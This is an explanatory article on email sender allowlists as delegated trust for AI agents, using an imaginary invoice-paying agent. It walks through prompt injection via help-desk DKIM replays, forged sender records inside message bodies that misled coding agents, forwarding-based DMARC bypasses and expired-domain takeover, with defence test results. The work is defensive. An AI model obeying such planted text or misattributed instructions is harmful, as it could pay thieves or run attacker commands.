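# Sender allowlists as delegated trust, and what happens when a trusted domain is compromised

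## What a sender allowlist is and what trust it delegates

A sender allowlist is a list of senders whose messages a system accepts or acts on, while it drops messages from everyone else or checks them more strictly. Each entry names a single address (billing@supplier.example), a whole domain (supplier.example, which covers every address ending that way) or an account ID on a chat platform. Mail administrators have long used these lists to keep spam filters from blocking wanted mail. More recently, the same kind of list has been used to control whose messages can trigger an AI agent to act.

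The owner of an allowlist has a particular party in mind, such as a supplier or a colleague, and lists a name that party uses. The software then compares names, so anyone who can currently send messages that match the entry gets the treatment the owner meant for that party. The sender is usually the party the owner had in mind, but someone else can register a lapsed domain or break into a mailbox, and the allowlist entry will look the same.

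### Skipping the filter and starting the work

The older use of the list is for mail delivery. A company that runs its mail on Google Workspace can give Gmail a list of trusted addresses or entire domains, and mail from them bypasses the spam filter. (Google's *Allowlists, denylists, and approved senders* calls this an approved senders list and uses "allowlist" for a list of server IP addresses.) According to Google's *Add custom spam filters to Gmail*, spam from an approved sender lands in the inbox with a banner explaining that the organisation's settings kept it out of the spam folder. Administrators can choose another option that also hides warnings about suspicious messages. Gmail still stops messages that carry a virus or are part of a larger attack.

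Microsoft offers much the same thing, but *Create safe sender lists in EOP*, written for administrators of its mail-filtering service, warns that Outlook's Safe Senders list "creates a high risk of attackers successfully delivering email to the Inbox". Microsoft does not let these lists override its verdicts of malware or high-confidence phishing. It also tells administrators to bypass filters only temporarily, and advises against leaving a domain on the list permanently unless they disagree with Microsoft's verdict on the mail.

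A bad entry in a spam filter's allowlist removes one layer of protection. The malware scan still runs, and the person who opens the message may well think it looks odd.

The second use removes that person. An agent, here, is software built on a language model that reads messages and can take actions such as replying, paying or running commands. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes how one runs. The software sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools it can call. If the model calls a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything back. The cycle ends when the model replies with text and no tool call. An email that the agent opens goes into the same conversation as its user's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows the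 attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a feature called channels that pushes messages from Telegram, Discord or iMessage into a running session. Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes a channel without a sender check as a prompt injection vector, since anyone who can reach it can put text in front of the model. A sender allowlist is one of the obvious defences. According to Anthropic, each approved channel plugin keeps a list of permitted sender IDs and silently drops messages from everyone else.

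An allowlist meant to fix mail delivery can come to influence what an agent does without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a clerk lists a supplier's domain because its invoices keep going to junk, and a year later the firm connects an agent to the same inbox. The clerk's entry now helps determine what the agent reads and acts on.

### A payments agent with fifty suppliers

The running example is a firm whose payments agent watches a single mailbox. The agent's allowlist has 50 entries, each a supplier's whole domain, including supplier.example. When mail arrives from a listed domain, the agent reads it, compares any invoice with the firm's orders, and pays. It can also answer questions about past payments and change the bank details on file for a supplier. Mail from any other domain goes to a folder for a human clerk.

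The firm is imaginary, but similar systems exist. Alhindi built an accounts-payable team in which one agent reads supplier email, another checks invoices against orders and receipts, and two more approve and make the payments. Microsoft's commercial accounting software, Business Central, has a Payables Agent that handles the earlier part of the job, turning emailed PDF invoices into drafts for people to review.

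Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* says that the agent processes any email sent to its mailbox with a PDF attached, and recommends keeping the mailbox internal and not exposing it to vendors. Employees then forward the invoices and are the first to check them for fraud. The imaginary firm has chosen the more convenient arrangement, in which suppliers email the agent directly, so the list of 50 domains has to replace the employees' check.

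### Everyone behind a domain name

A domain is an internet name that its holder rents and must keep renewing. A registrar is the company that sells and renews the registration. The Domain Name System, or DNS, is the public directory where computers look up, among other things, which servers receive a domain's mail. A DNS host is the company whose servers publish the domain's DNS records. A mail provider runs the mailboxes. Many businesses also use outside sending services, such as an invoicing tool or a newsletter company, to send mail under their own domain.

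Each of these parties has some control over which emails the payments agent trusts. Someone who controls the registrar account for supplier.example can point the domain at their own DNS servers, and so control its DNS records and everything that depends on them. Someone with only the DNS host account can still redirect the supplier's incoming mail and authorise new servers to send in its name. The mail provider, or an intruder in the supplier's administrator account there, can open a new mailbox such as accounts2@supplier.example. The invoicing tool can send as supplier.example because the supplier pays for that service. The allowlist entry covers the whole domain, so it also matches mail from the receptionist, last summer's intern, the head of finance, and anyone who has their passwords.

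A domain can authorise a very large number of machines to send its mail. Its owner lists them in a DNS record under SPF, which is one of three standards (with DKIM and DMARC) for checking a message against its claimed domain. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a large study of these records, cites an earlier finding that popular domains generally have fewer than 20 servers for receiving mail, and conjectures that they should not need vastly more for sending it. Many of the domains it examined authorise orders of magnitude more, and a sizeable group authorises over 100,000 addresses. Records reach that size because they list very large address ranges or include another organisation's entire list. An address in such a range may well belong to a hosting company with thousands of other customers.

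This is why an allowlist entry delegates trust. The firm has let supplier.example's management decide who can write to its payments agent, and management has passed parts of that power to four or five other companies, which the firm did not choose and probably couldn't name. The supplier can replace any of them without telling the firm.

The chance that an allowlist includes a compromised sender grows with the number of entries. If each entry has a chance p of coming under an attacker's control in a given year, and the entries fail independently, the chance that at least one of n entries does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 50 entries and a p of 1% (a number chosen only for illustration), that is about 39%. The entries are probably not fully independent, because suppliers share registrars and mail providers. If failures cluster, the chance of at least one in a year is lower than 39%, but the chance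 of several at once is higher than it would be if they were independent.

Listing billing@supplier.example instead of the whole domain would stop the agent from accepting mail from the receptionist's and the intern's addresses. The allowlist would still rely on the registrar, the DNS host and the mail provider, and the agent would ignore genuine invoices once the supplier's billing clerk moved to a new address. Avoiding that problem is a large part of the appeal of listing whole domains.

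### Three questions that an entry merges

When an agent acts on a message that matches an allowlist entry, the system has in effect settled three separate questions: who sent the message, whether the sender is honest, and whether the sender may make that particular request.

A firm might receive an email from billing@supplier.example announcing that the supplier has changed banks. An allowlist match is some evidence of who sent it, and good evidence if the mail system has checked that the domain authorised the message. Even then, the evidence is only about the domain, since a thief using the billing clerk's mailbox would produce the same match. A match is no evidence that the sender is honest, because real employees of real suppliers sometimes commit fraud. Even if the sender were known to be genuine and honest, the firm would still have to decide what the sender may request. A supplier can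 reasonably ask when its invoice will be paid. Whether it can change its own bank details by email alone depends on the firm's policy, and it has no business changing another supplier's.

Some products do separate the questions. Business Central also has a Sales Order Agent, which answers customers' emails with quotes. It first identifies the customer from the sender's address and then, according to Microsoft, restricts itself to that customer's quotes and orders. If it finds no matching contact, it filters out every document and may ask a human for help. Because identification still depends on the address, an impostor who writes from customer A's address can get at A's documents, but only A's.

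Human reviewers are left to judge whether a sender is honest. Microsoft's *Set up Sales Order Agent* describes separate review settings for messages from registered and unregistered senders, both of which require review of every message by default. A busy administrator might relax only the setting for registered senders, and being in the contacts file would then count as evidence of good faith.

Claude Code's channels instead give each allowlist entry more authority. When the agent needs approval to run a command, a channel can forward the request to the user's phone, and anyone on the allowlist for sending messages can also approve it. Anthropic therefore tells users to list only senders they trust with that authority. This is harmless for a programmer who lists only their own Telegram account, but it would be a poor arrangement for a list of suppliers.

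An agent can also keep the third question open by itself. In a test from *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a user named Evan asked the agent to email Carla, and the correspondence from Carla included a request to write to a moving company. In all three runs, the agent did not contact the movers and instead checked with Evan, pointing out that "you only told me to contact Carla". Evan had chosen Carla as a correspondent, but the agent did not take that as permission for her to assign new tasks.

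### Who can trigger the agent, and whose text it reads

An allowlist checks the sender of a message, but the text that reaches the model often has several authors. OpenClaw is agent software that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat accounts such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Its *Access control and allowlists* distinguishes trigger authorisation, which is who can start the agent, from context visibility, which is what supplementary text the model gets with the request (quoted messages, thread history and details of forwarded messages).

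Suppose Ana is on the list and Ben isn't, and both are in a group chat with the agent. Ben posts something and the agent does nothing. Ana then replies to Ben's post, mentions the agent and asks it to deal with the post. Under the default setting, the model receives Ben's post as quoted text, along with whatever thread history the platform supplies. A stricter setting includes supplementary text only from listed senders, so the model doesn't receive Ben's post. A third setting does the same but keeps the one message Ana explicitly quoted.

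The default matters because of how the software assigns permissions. OpenClaw's *Groups* specifies that the tools available in a turn depend on who made the request, not on every sender whose words are in the prompt. If Ana makes a request and the prompt includes a post from Ben that contains an injected instruction, the model reads that instruction during a turn that runs with Ana's permissions.

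If someone reports that the model can see text from unlisted senders, OpenClaw treats this as a hardening issue and not, by itself, as a breach of access control. That seems reasonable for a personal assistant in a family chat, but less so for an agent that pays invoices. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains why: "The content itself is a threat surface, not just the sender."

Anthropic made a stricter choice for Claude Tag, its agent for the workplace chat platform Slack. Administrators can limit its use to certain roles. According to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, members without those roles can't trigger the agent, and when they reply in a colleague's thread, the model receives notice of the message but not its text.

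Email makes this kind of filtering harder. A chat platform labels every message with its author's account, so software can sort the text by author. In an email, the quoted part of a thread is ordinary body text that the latest sender can edit, and an attachment may come from anywhere. If a clerk at supplier.example forwards an invoice from a subcontractor that is not one of the 50 suppliers, the subcontractor's words reach the payments agent under the supplier's name.

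### How entries get onto the list

Somebody in accounts at the imaginary firm typed in all 50 entries by hand, which is still the simplest method. They presumably took each domain from a contract or an old invoice.

Software can also build the list from past correspondence. Outlook has one checkbox for trusting mail from the user's contacts and another to "Automatically add people I email to the Safe Senders List". This is reasonable because people seldom write to spammers. But automatic replies are also outgoing mail, and some of these systems have listed spammers because a user's out-of-office message answered them. Others have stored only the domain part of each address, which lets in everybody else at that domain. An agent that replies to mail would make the first problem worse if its list grew by the same rule, because an attacker would only need to get one reply from it to be listed.

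Chat-based agents have introduced a third method, the pairing code, which OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes. A stranger who messages the agent gets back an eight-character code, and the software does not process the message until the owner approves the request. The code expires after an hour, and each channel account holds at most three pending requests. Approval covers only direct messages, so the same person needs a separate entry to trigger the agent in a group. On a new installation, the owner can accidentally grant more access than this. If nobody is command owner yet and the owner uses the command line to approve the first request, the sender also becomes command owner, with access to privileged commands and to the prompts for approving them. The graphical interface offers this role as a separate choice.

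Claude Code uses pairing for Telegram and Discord. The user messages their own bot, receives a code, and approves it inside the Claude Code session, and the plugin then adds their account ID to the allowlist. iMessage doesn't use codes. The user's own addresses pass automatically, and the user adds anyone else by hand.

How well a code establishes a sender's identity depends on who is at each end. With Claude Code, the same person holds the phone and sits at the keyboard, so the code ties the account firmly to its owner, at least on that day. An OpenClaw owner who approves somebody else has only the sender's ID and a few details to go on, unless they phone that person and ask them to read out the code. The payments firm had even less to go on when it typed in its 50 domains. If the old invoice on the clerk's desk was a forgery from supp1ier.example, with the digit 1 in place of the letter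 l, the wrong domain has been on the list from the first day.

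## How a message is matched to a list entry

Suppose the clerk typed the right domain, and supplier.example now emails an invoice to the payments agent. Before the firm's software can compare the sender with its 50 entries, it has to determine which address counts as the sender's and whether that address is genuine. An email carries two sender addresses, and whoever sends it can type anything into both.

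### From the envelope to a DMARC result

*Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2023) compares the design of email to paper mail. The sending server first hands over an envelope, which holds the recipient's address and an address for returning undeliverable mail (the envelope sender). The letter inside has its own From line, which mail programs show to the reader. Servers route by the envelope and ignore the From line. The envelope sender and the From address often match but don't have to. For example, an invoice might have bounces@mail.supplier.example as its envelope sender and billing@supplier.example in its From line.

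The firm's mail server starts with SPF. It takes the domain, mail.supplier.example, from the envelope sender and checks whether that domain's SPF record lists the connecting server. If it does, SPF passes. SPF does not check the From line, so a thief can register another domain, publish an SPF record for it, use it in the envelope sender, and still pass SPF with billing@supplier.example in the From line.

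With DKIM, the supplier's mail system uses a private key to sign the body of the message and selected header lines, including the From line. It attaches the signature in a header that also names the signing domain. The firm's server fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. But the thief can also produce a valid signature by using a key for the thief's own domain.

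DMARC deals with both tricks by tying the checks to the From line. The firm's server looks for the From domain's DMARC record (here at _dmarc.supplier.example) and compares the From domain with the domains that SPF and DKIM have verified. The message passes if the record exists and at least one verified domain aligns with the From domain.

Alignment can be strict, which requires identical names, or relaxed, which requires only a shared organisational domain (roughly, the name the organisation registered). Relaxed is the default, and Herr and Levine (2026) write in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* that nearly all domain owners have found it sufficient. Under the relaxed rule, mail.supplier.example aligns with supplier.example, so the invoice passes. The thief's domain aligns with neither. However, the relaxed rule also lets someone who controls only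 a forgotten subdomain, such as old-shop.supplier.example, send mail as billing@supplier.example and pass.

Messages sent through outside services often fail alignment. In Microsoft's example, the airline Blue Yonder hires Margie's Travel to send its advertising. The From line has the airline's domain and the envelope has the travel company's, so an SPF pass for the travel company doesn't count towards DMARC. The message can still pass DMARC if the travel company signs it with a DKIM key for the airline's domain. If supplier.example never sets up this signing with its invoicing tool, its real invoices will fail.

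The DMARC rules in force in late 2026 were published on 20 May that year. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the internet's main standards body released them in three documents, with the core protocol in RFC 9989, edited by Herr and Levine. RFC 9989 replaces RFC 7489, a 2015 document with only informational status, and puts DMARC on the formal standards track. The test for a pass has not changed. The main technical change is how a receiver finds the organisational domain. Software used to consult a public list of suffixes, such as .co.uk, under which unrelated parties can register names. It now walks up the DNS, looking for DMARC records at mail.supplier.example, then supplier.example, and so on. The two methods should give the same answer for an ordinary company domain.

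### What a pass proves

The firm's server writes its findings into a header called Authentication-Results, where the software in front of the agent can look for "dmarc=pass". The software must read the header that the firm's own server added, since a sender can include a forged one. It then compares the sender's domain with the list. If it only tests whether the domain ends in "supplier.example", then notsupplier.example matches too, and anyone can register that domain and legitimately pass DMARC with it.

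If the comparison is sound, the firm knows that the owner of supplier.example authorised the use of its domain in this message. Herr and Levine claim only this much for a pass, which is not an assessment of the message or the domain's owner. Receivers may still reject mail that passes.

DMARC also doesn't verify the part of the address before the @ sign, which weakens entries for a single address. If the firm lists billing@supplier.example instead of the whole domain, DMARC still checks only supplier.example. The supplier's own mail system determines whether the intern can send mail with "billing" in the From line. Liu and colleagues found that the large providers restrict what their customers can put there, but the firm can't see whether a given supplier's provider or invoicing tool does. A narrow entry is still useful because a dishonest insider has to get past any such restriction.

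A DMARC fail also does not prove that a message is forged, since genuine mail fails fairly often. When a trade association forwards a supplier's message to its members, the message arrives from the association's server, which is not in the supplier's SPF record. The DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, but it breaks if a mailing list adds a footer or a subject prefix.

Domain owners publish a policy for failing mail, which can be "none" (no preference), "quarantine" (treat as suspicious) or "reject". Receivers don't have to follow it, and Herr and Levine tell them not to reject a message solely because the policy is "reject". Without other evidence, they should treat such a message as if the policy were "quarantine". In 2023 Liu and colleagues found that five mail providers, including Outlook, put mail forged to look like it came from a domain with a "reject" policy in the spam folder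 instead of refusing it. An agent with access to the whole mailbox may read that folder, which people mostly ignore.

The payments firm can avoid depending on the supplier's DMARC policy by requiring a DMARC pass before a message reaches the agent and sending everything else to the clerk. Mail from a supplier with no DMARC record neither passes nor fails, so it would also go to the clerk. So will some forwarded invoices, which will take some of the clerk's time.

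### Matching the From line alone

Many allowlists don't require a message to pass authentication, so an attacker can satisfy them without compromising anything. Microsoft's *How to securely add a sender to an allow list*, an older guide for administrators, describes the usual mistake. An administrator writes a rule that skips spam filtering whenever the domain in the From line matches a given name. The rule admits anyone who types that domain, not just the sender the administrator meant to allow. An attacker can easily guess the entries without seeing the list, because companies list their suppliers and their own domains, and executives list each other.

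Microsoft now ranks five ways for its business customers to mark a sender as safe. The table gives them from most to least recommended.

| Method | What a message has to match | What a match skips |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant Allow/Block List | Sender's address or domain | The filter's verdict on the sender; authentication, link and file checks still apply |
| Mail flow rule | From domain, plus a DMARC pass or a known server address | Spam filtering |
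| Outlook Safe Senders | From address | Filtering for spam, spoofing and ordinary phishing, in one mailbox |
| IP Allow List | Address of the sending server | Spam filtering and authentication |
| Allowed sender or domain list | From address | Filtering for spam, spoofing and ordinary phishing, and authentication |

The order mostly follows how much checking remains after a match. An entry in the Tenant Allow/Block List removes one reason to block a message and leaves the other filters running. For mail that fails authentication for a known and harmless reason, Microsoft offers a special entry that pairs the address in the From line with the infrastructure that sends the mail. The entry allows only that combination, so an attacker using a different server can't exploit it. Unlike ordinary entries, however, it never expires.

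The allowed-domain list is at the bottom of the ranking because a match there turns off SPF, DKIM and DMARC checking along with the spam filter. Those checks are the only test of whether the sender's domain is genuine, but failing them is a common reason the filter blocks wanted mail. Microsoft promised in an older guide that the service would ignore any allow entry if the message failed authentication. The later ranking describes a narrower change. Since September 2022, mail from an organisation's own listed domains has had to pass authentication before it can skip the filter. Mail from other listed domains, including those of suppliers, still skips authentication.

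The mail flow rule is the closest model for an agent's allowlist. Microsoft's instructions require the sender's domain to match and the Authentication-Results header to contain either "dmarc=pass" or "dmarc=bestguesspass". The second value means that the domain has no DMARC record but the message would have passed if it had one. If the domain doesn't authenticate its mail, the administrator can replace the header condition with a particular server address or a range of at most 256 addresses, but should avoid ranges that belong to shared services. Microsoft warns administrators never to use the domain as the only condition.

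This problem extends beyond Microsoft. All 16 providers that Liu and colleagues tested let users exempt at least some domains from DMARC decisions. Yahoo allowed this only for domains with a DMARC policy of "none", while Fastmail and three others allowed it for any domain. Anyone who connects an agent to an existing mailbox should therefore check whether its allowlist entries require authentication or bypass it.

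### Display names, chat rooms and empty lists

A From line can contain a display name as well as an address, and the sender chooses both. A thief who owns cheap-domain.example can send mail as "Supplier Accounts" from that domain, sign it correctly and pass DMARC, which doesn't check the display name. Software that compares addresses will reject the message. Systems that match on the display name are at risk, as are those that give the model only the name and rely on it to identify the sender.

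A From line can also contain more than one address. Herr and Levine warn that an attacker can use this to escape DMARC, which is built for messages with exactly one From domain, and the reader's mail program may then display the forged address. An allowlist has a similar weakness if one component verifies the first address and another compares the second with the list. Most messages with multiple From addresses are abusive, so an agent's mail filter loses little by refusing them all.

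Chat platforms remove much of this trouble. Telegram, for example, attaches a numeric account ID to each message, which the sender can't alter. Users can change their usernames and display names, so an allowlist should hold the number. But each message also carries the ID of the chat it belongs to, and in a private conversation with a bot, that ID is the same as the sender's account ID. A programmer who compares the chat ID with the list will therefore see the check work when testing it in a private conversation. If someone later adds the bot to a group and lists the group's ID, the check passes for every member, including people who join afterwards. Whoever manages the group then decides who can start the agent.

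An empty list can fail just as badly, because a programmer may take it to mean either that nobody has permission or that the owner hasn't set any restriction. OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes such a flaw in OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent software. It affected versions before 2026.2.22 if the owner had installed an optional plugin for BlueBubbles, which connects to iMessage. When the list of permitted senders was empty, neither the allowlist nor the pairing requirement had any effect, so strangers could send the agent direct messages.

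The entry rates the attack as complex and its direct effects as low, and the flaw affects only one plugin. It's still a problem because owners who relied on pairing codes to admit people had good reason to leave the list empty. An owner who emptied the list to block all senders would have let them in instead. A simple precaution is to test an allowlist with a message from an account that isn't on it, then repeat the test with the list empty.

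### Forged mail that passes DMARC

Requiring a DMARC pass stops a thief who only types supplier.example into the From line. It doesn't stop every forgery, because SPF is based on the assumption that nobody else uses a domain's mail servers. That was reasonable in the early 2000s, but a supplier now typically rents mailboxes from a large provider and lists the provider's servers in its SPF record, as thousands of other customers do. Any of those customers could pass SPF as another unless the provider stopped them from using each other's domains in the From line.

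Liu and colleagues found that automatic forwarding could get around that restriction. They opened accounts at 16 mail providers and set up lists on four mailing-list services, then sent genuine and forged messages through every combination of forwarder and recipient. Their broadest attack worked against domains that included Outlook's servers in their SPF records. One was state.gov, the US State Department's domain, which had a DMARC policy of "reject".

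The attacker opens a personal Outlook account and sets it to forward everything to the victim, which doesn't require the victim's consent. The attacker then sends a message from their own server to this account, with a state.gov address in the From line. The message fails DMARC and Outlook would normally quarantine it, but the attacker has added the forged address to the account's allowlist, so Outlook forwards it and rewrites the envelope sender to match the From line. The victim's server receives a message with state.gov on the envelope and in the From line, sent from a server that state.gov has authorised. SPF passes and the domains align, so DMARC passes. In the tests, such messages reached a Gmail inbox with no warning.

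The same method worked through five smaller providers, including iCloud. Together these left more than 12% of the 100,000 most popular domains, and 32% of US .gov domains, open to forgery. Outlook specially protected a small set of frequently forged domains, but that set is unlikely to include a medium-sized supplier. This is the most worrying result in the study for the payments firm, because a forged invoice from supplier.example would have arrived with a genuine "dmarc=pass" in its header, and Microsoft's recommended mail flow rule would have let it in.

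Other attacks in the study would have failed against that rule. Gmail and Outlook relaxed their checks on mail forwarded by well-known providers, assuming those providers would have caught any forgery. An attacker could use this to get mail that failed both SPF and DMARC into a Gmail inbox if the forged domain's policy was anything other than "reject", or into an Outlook inbox if the policy was "none". The message's header would not show a pass, however, so an agent that requires one would ignore it.

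Forged messages could also get through mailing lists. If an organisation runs a list under its own domain and has a DMARC policy of "none", the list can accept a message forged to look as if a colleague sent it, then forward it to members with an envelope sender that passes authentication. About 10% of .edu domains and 5% of .gov domains were potentially vulnerable to this.

Most of the providers had responded by the time the study came out. Gmail and Hushmail fixed the problems. Microsoft began to reject forged mail from domains with a "reject" policy, which protects state.gov but not a supplier whose policy is "none". Apple made a similar partial fix to iCloud. Mail2World remained vulnerable, and Runbox didn't regard the behaviour as a flaw. These findings are from 2023, and the providers may have changed since. As Liu and colleagues point out, the firm's protection depends on the forwarding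 rules of a company that may have no dealings with either the firm or the supplier.

A receiver could be stricter than DMARC and accept only messages with an aligned DKIM signature. That would probably have stopped the Outlook attack, which relied on SPF, but not the iCloud version, because iCloud added valid signatures to forged mail from domains that it hosted. Herr and Levine report that the working group behind the new DMARC standard debated dropping SPF altogether but could not agree. They instead describe how a domain owner can mark an overly broad source in its SPF record so that it doesn't count towards a DMARC pass. Again, the firm would depend on the supplier to do this. These attacks work even while every domain is still under its rightful owner's control. An attacker who takes over a server list that other domains include in their SPF records can do more.

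### Replaying a signed message

A DKIM signature covers the text and some of the headers but not the envelope, so it remains valid wherever the message is sent next. Anyone who has received a signed message from supplier.example can send it, unaltered, from their own server to the payments agent, which is called a DKIM replay. SPF fails or doesn't align, but the DKIM signature is still valid and aligned, and one aligned result is enough for a DMARC pass.

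The attacker can't change the signed parts of a message, so the trick depends on what the supplier can be induced to sign. An old invoice would be a poor choice because the agent compares invoices with the firm's orders. A help desk's automatic reply is more promising. The attacker writes to the help desk with a paragraph addressed to an AI agent, the reply quotes that paragraph, and the supplier's mail system signs the whole reply. The attacker then sends the reply on to the agent. Everything in the header is genuine, although nobody at the supplier wrote the quoted paragraph or knows where it went.

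Replay is hard to prevent because honest forwarding also depends on the signature staying valid when a message is re-sent. Herr and Levine require domains with a "reject" policy to sign their mail for this reason, and a receiver can't tell a forwarded message from a replayed one by the signature alone. There are partial remedies. A signer can put an expiry time in the signature. The To line is usually among the signed headers, so the firm's software can check whether it contains the agent's address. In the help-desk example, it would contain the attacker's. The software can also refuse a message whose identifier it has seen before. This catches a repeat of a message the agent has already received, but not the first replay of a message the supplier sent to someone else.

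### Forged senders inside the text

Once a message passes every check, the software puts it into the model's conversation, usually as structured text with separate fields for the sender's address and the body. Unlike a conventional program, which can easily tell these fields apart, a language model reads them as one stretch of text and can get the boundaries wrong.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who sends an email from attacker@gmail.com. Its body contains text that looks like the end of one email record and the start of another, supposedly from alice@gmail.com. The mail software treats this as one message with some odd punctuation, but the model may read it as two, one of them from Alice. The text doesn't need to contain instructions for the model, which continues with the user's task but is mistaken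 about who wrote what.

A sender allowlist offers incomplete protection. It stops attacks from strangers it excludes, because an attacker has to get text in front of the model. But one of the payments firm's 50 listed suppliers could send a message containing a fake record in which another supplier appears to announce new bank details. The list would match the real sender correctly, but the model would then attribute the fake record to the other supplier. A replayed or forwarded message could carry the fake record just as well.

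Choi and colleagues first tested whether models misread records in this way. They built 157 test cases from emails, calendar entries, code comments, web pages and similar material, with questions such as who wrote the first comment. They tested six models from 2025, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the records were in JSON, a common data format, each model returned the attacker's false value in 31% to 43% of the attacks. Mail software usually puts a backslash before any quotation mark in the body, but this didn't prevent the misreading. Imitations that no conventional program would accept also worked. When the attacker used dollar signs in place of quotation marks, GPT-5.2 still returned the false value in 39% of the attacks. The completeness of the fake record mattered more. When the attacker used stray fields that didn't form a whole record, the success rate dropped to between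 12% and 20%.

Choi and colleagues also attacked three deployed coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A developer asks the agent to fix an error by applying the solution that a project's maintainer posted in an online discussion, and to follow nobody else. That instruction is a small sender allowlist, with the model doing the matching. An outsider then posts a comment containing a fake second comment, which appears to come from the maintainer and includes a command to run. All three agents were vulnerable. By default, the agents ask the developer to approve commands, but their explanation attributes the command to the maintainer. Choi and colleagues therefore expect developers to approve it, though they didn't test this on developers.

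One test of defences put an agent based on GPT-5.2 through 108 forged-data attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, files and bank accounts. It also included 935 conventional prompt injections, in which the planted text gives the agent orders. The conventional injections succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence, while the forged-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time.

| Defence added to the agent | Attack success rate for forged data |
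|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Classifier that screens incoming text (Prompt Guard 2) | 50.0% |
| Second model that compares actions with the user's request (AlignmentCheck) | 45.4% |
| Planning before reading outside text (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model for reading untrusted text (CaMeL, no policies) | 25.0% |
| The same, with tracking of where data came from (CaMeL, normal) | 23.1% |
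| Rules limiting each tool call (Progent) | 22.2% |
| The strictest form of data tracking (CaMeL, strict) | 0% |

The classifier flagged none of the 108 attacks because it looks for planted instructions and they contained none. Random suffixes rename a field such as "sender" to something like "sender_f7x9k2" for each run, so that an attacker can't imitate it. This cut the attack success rate to 3% or less in the simpler test of reading records. It worked less well in the simulated office because some attacks add a fake item to a list that the agent processes as a whole. For example, an agent adding up a transaction history will count a false transaction even though its field names are wrong.

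Strict data tracking stopped everything, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. That share stayed above 80% with Progent and with the random suffixes. The normal version of CaMeL had a bug that lost track of where some data came from, so its 23.1% probably understates what the design can do.

In all of these tests, the agent software had the real sender field, which was accurate. The payments firm can therefore have ordinary code take the supplier's identity from the verified header and pass it to the payment tool, so the model never has to infer from the text which supplier is writing. A fake record can still mislead the model about an amount or an invoice number, but it can't turn a request from one supplier into a request from another.

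## When a listed domain expires and someone else registers it

If the supplier stops renewing supplier.example and a stranger registers it, the stranger becomes the domain's legitimate owner. Mail the stranger sends from the domain is not forged, and it matches the entry that the clerk typed. The payments firm can therefore end up paying a thief even if it requires a DMARC pass, compares domains correctly and takes each supplier's identity from the verified header.

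Lever, Walls and colleagues, in *Domain-Z* (2016), use the term residual trust for the reputation that passes to a domain's next owner. Much of this trust is informal, such as a customer's memory of a web address. An allowlist entry is a written form of it that stays in force until someone deletes it.

### From expiry to release

A registration lasts for a year or more, and the rules for unrenewed domains depend on the domain's ending. Generic top-level domains, such as .com and .org, follow the rules of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system. Country endings have their own rules, and Infoblox, a network-security company, notes that some give the previous holder less time to recover the domain, or none.

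If supplier.example falls under the rules for generic top-level domains, ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires the registrar to send one reminder about a month before the domain expires, another about a week before, and a third within five days after. If the supplier still doesn't renew, the domain usually goes through a sequence that *WHOIS Lost in Translation* (Lauinger, Onarlioglu et al., 2016) describes in detail.

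| Stage | Usual length | Can the old owner recover it? | Does its email work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired but not deleted | Up to 45 days | Yes, by renewing | Perhaps at first, but not in the last eight days |
| Redemption period | 30 days | Yes, usually for a higher fee | No |
| Pending deletion | 5 days | No | No |
| Released | Until someone registers it | Only by registering it like anyone else | Once a new owner sets it up |

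The three waiting periods add up to 80 days, and earlier research often treated that as the rule, but Lauinger and colleagues found that registrars vary a good deal. A registrar may delete a domain as soon as it expires, and a stranger could then register it about 35 days later.

The loss of email is deliberate. ICANN's *5 Things every Domain Name Registrant should know* describes it as a last way of telling the owner that the domain has expired. An outage alerted the developers of the photo editor Gimp after they failed to renew gimp.org. According to Lever and colleagues, users noticed and reported it after some days, and the project recovered the domain in time. The warning is much weaker for a supplier that has closed, merged or changed its name, because nobody there is waiting for mail at the old address.

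Domain owners can also miss renewal reminders. If the supplier gave its registrar a contact address at supplier.example, the notice sent after expiry may go to a mailbox that no longer works. ICANN recommends a second contact address at another domain, and suggests that customers save the registrar's address as a "safe sender" so that the spam filter doesn't block the notice. Infoblox missed a few such emails and lost one of its own internal domains. The new owner asked for $40,000 to return it, and Infoblox declined.

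While the domain is out of service, the payments firm is fairly safe, because its mail server can't find the records that a message from supplier.example would need to pass DMARC. The risk rises once the name can be registered again. Drop-catching companies compete to register desirable names within seconds of release. A customer can backorder a name with one of these companies, which may auction it if several customers want it.

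Some registrars auction expired domains before deleting them. The buyer takes over the existing registration, which normally keeps its original creation date, so a check for newly created domains would not flag the domain after the sale. The domain may also avoid the long outage that would have given people the best chance to realise the supplier had lost it.

### Valid records from a new owner

Suppose a thief registers supplier.example on the day of its release. The old supplier's DNS records are gone, so the thief publishes new ones: a record naming a server to receive the domain's mail, an SPF record listing the thief's own sending server, the public half of a new DKIM key, and a DMARC record. The thief may well set the DMARC policy to "reject", which would make the domain look better run than it did under the supplier.

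An invoice from billing@supplier.example now passes SPF and DKIM, both aligned with the From line, and the firm's server correctly records "dmarc=pass" because the domain's new owner authorised the message.

The stricter settings from the previous section don't help, because the thief can satisfy strict alignment, or a rule that accepts only aligned DKIM signatures, as easily as the supplier could. Listing billing@supplier.example instead of the whole domain doesn't help either, since the thief can create any mailbox. If someone re-sends one of the supplier's old messages, its signature won't verify, because the old public key is no longer in the DNS.

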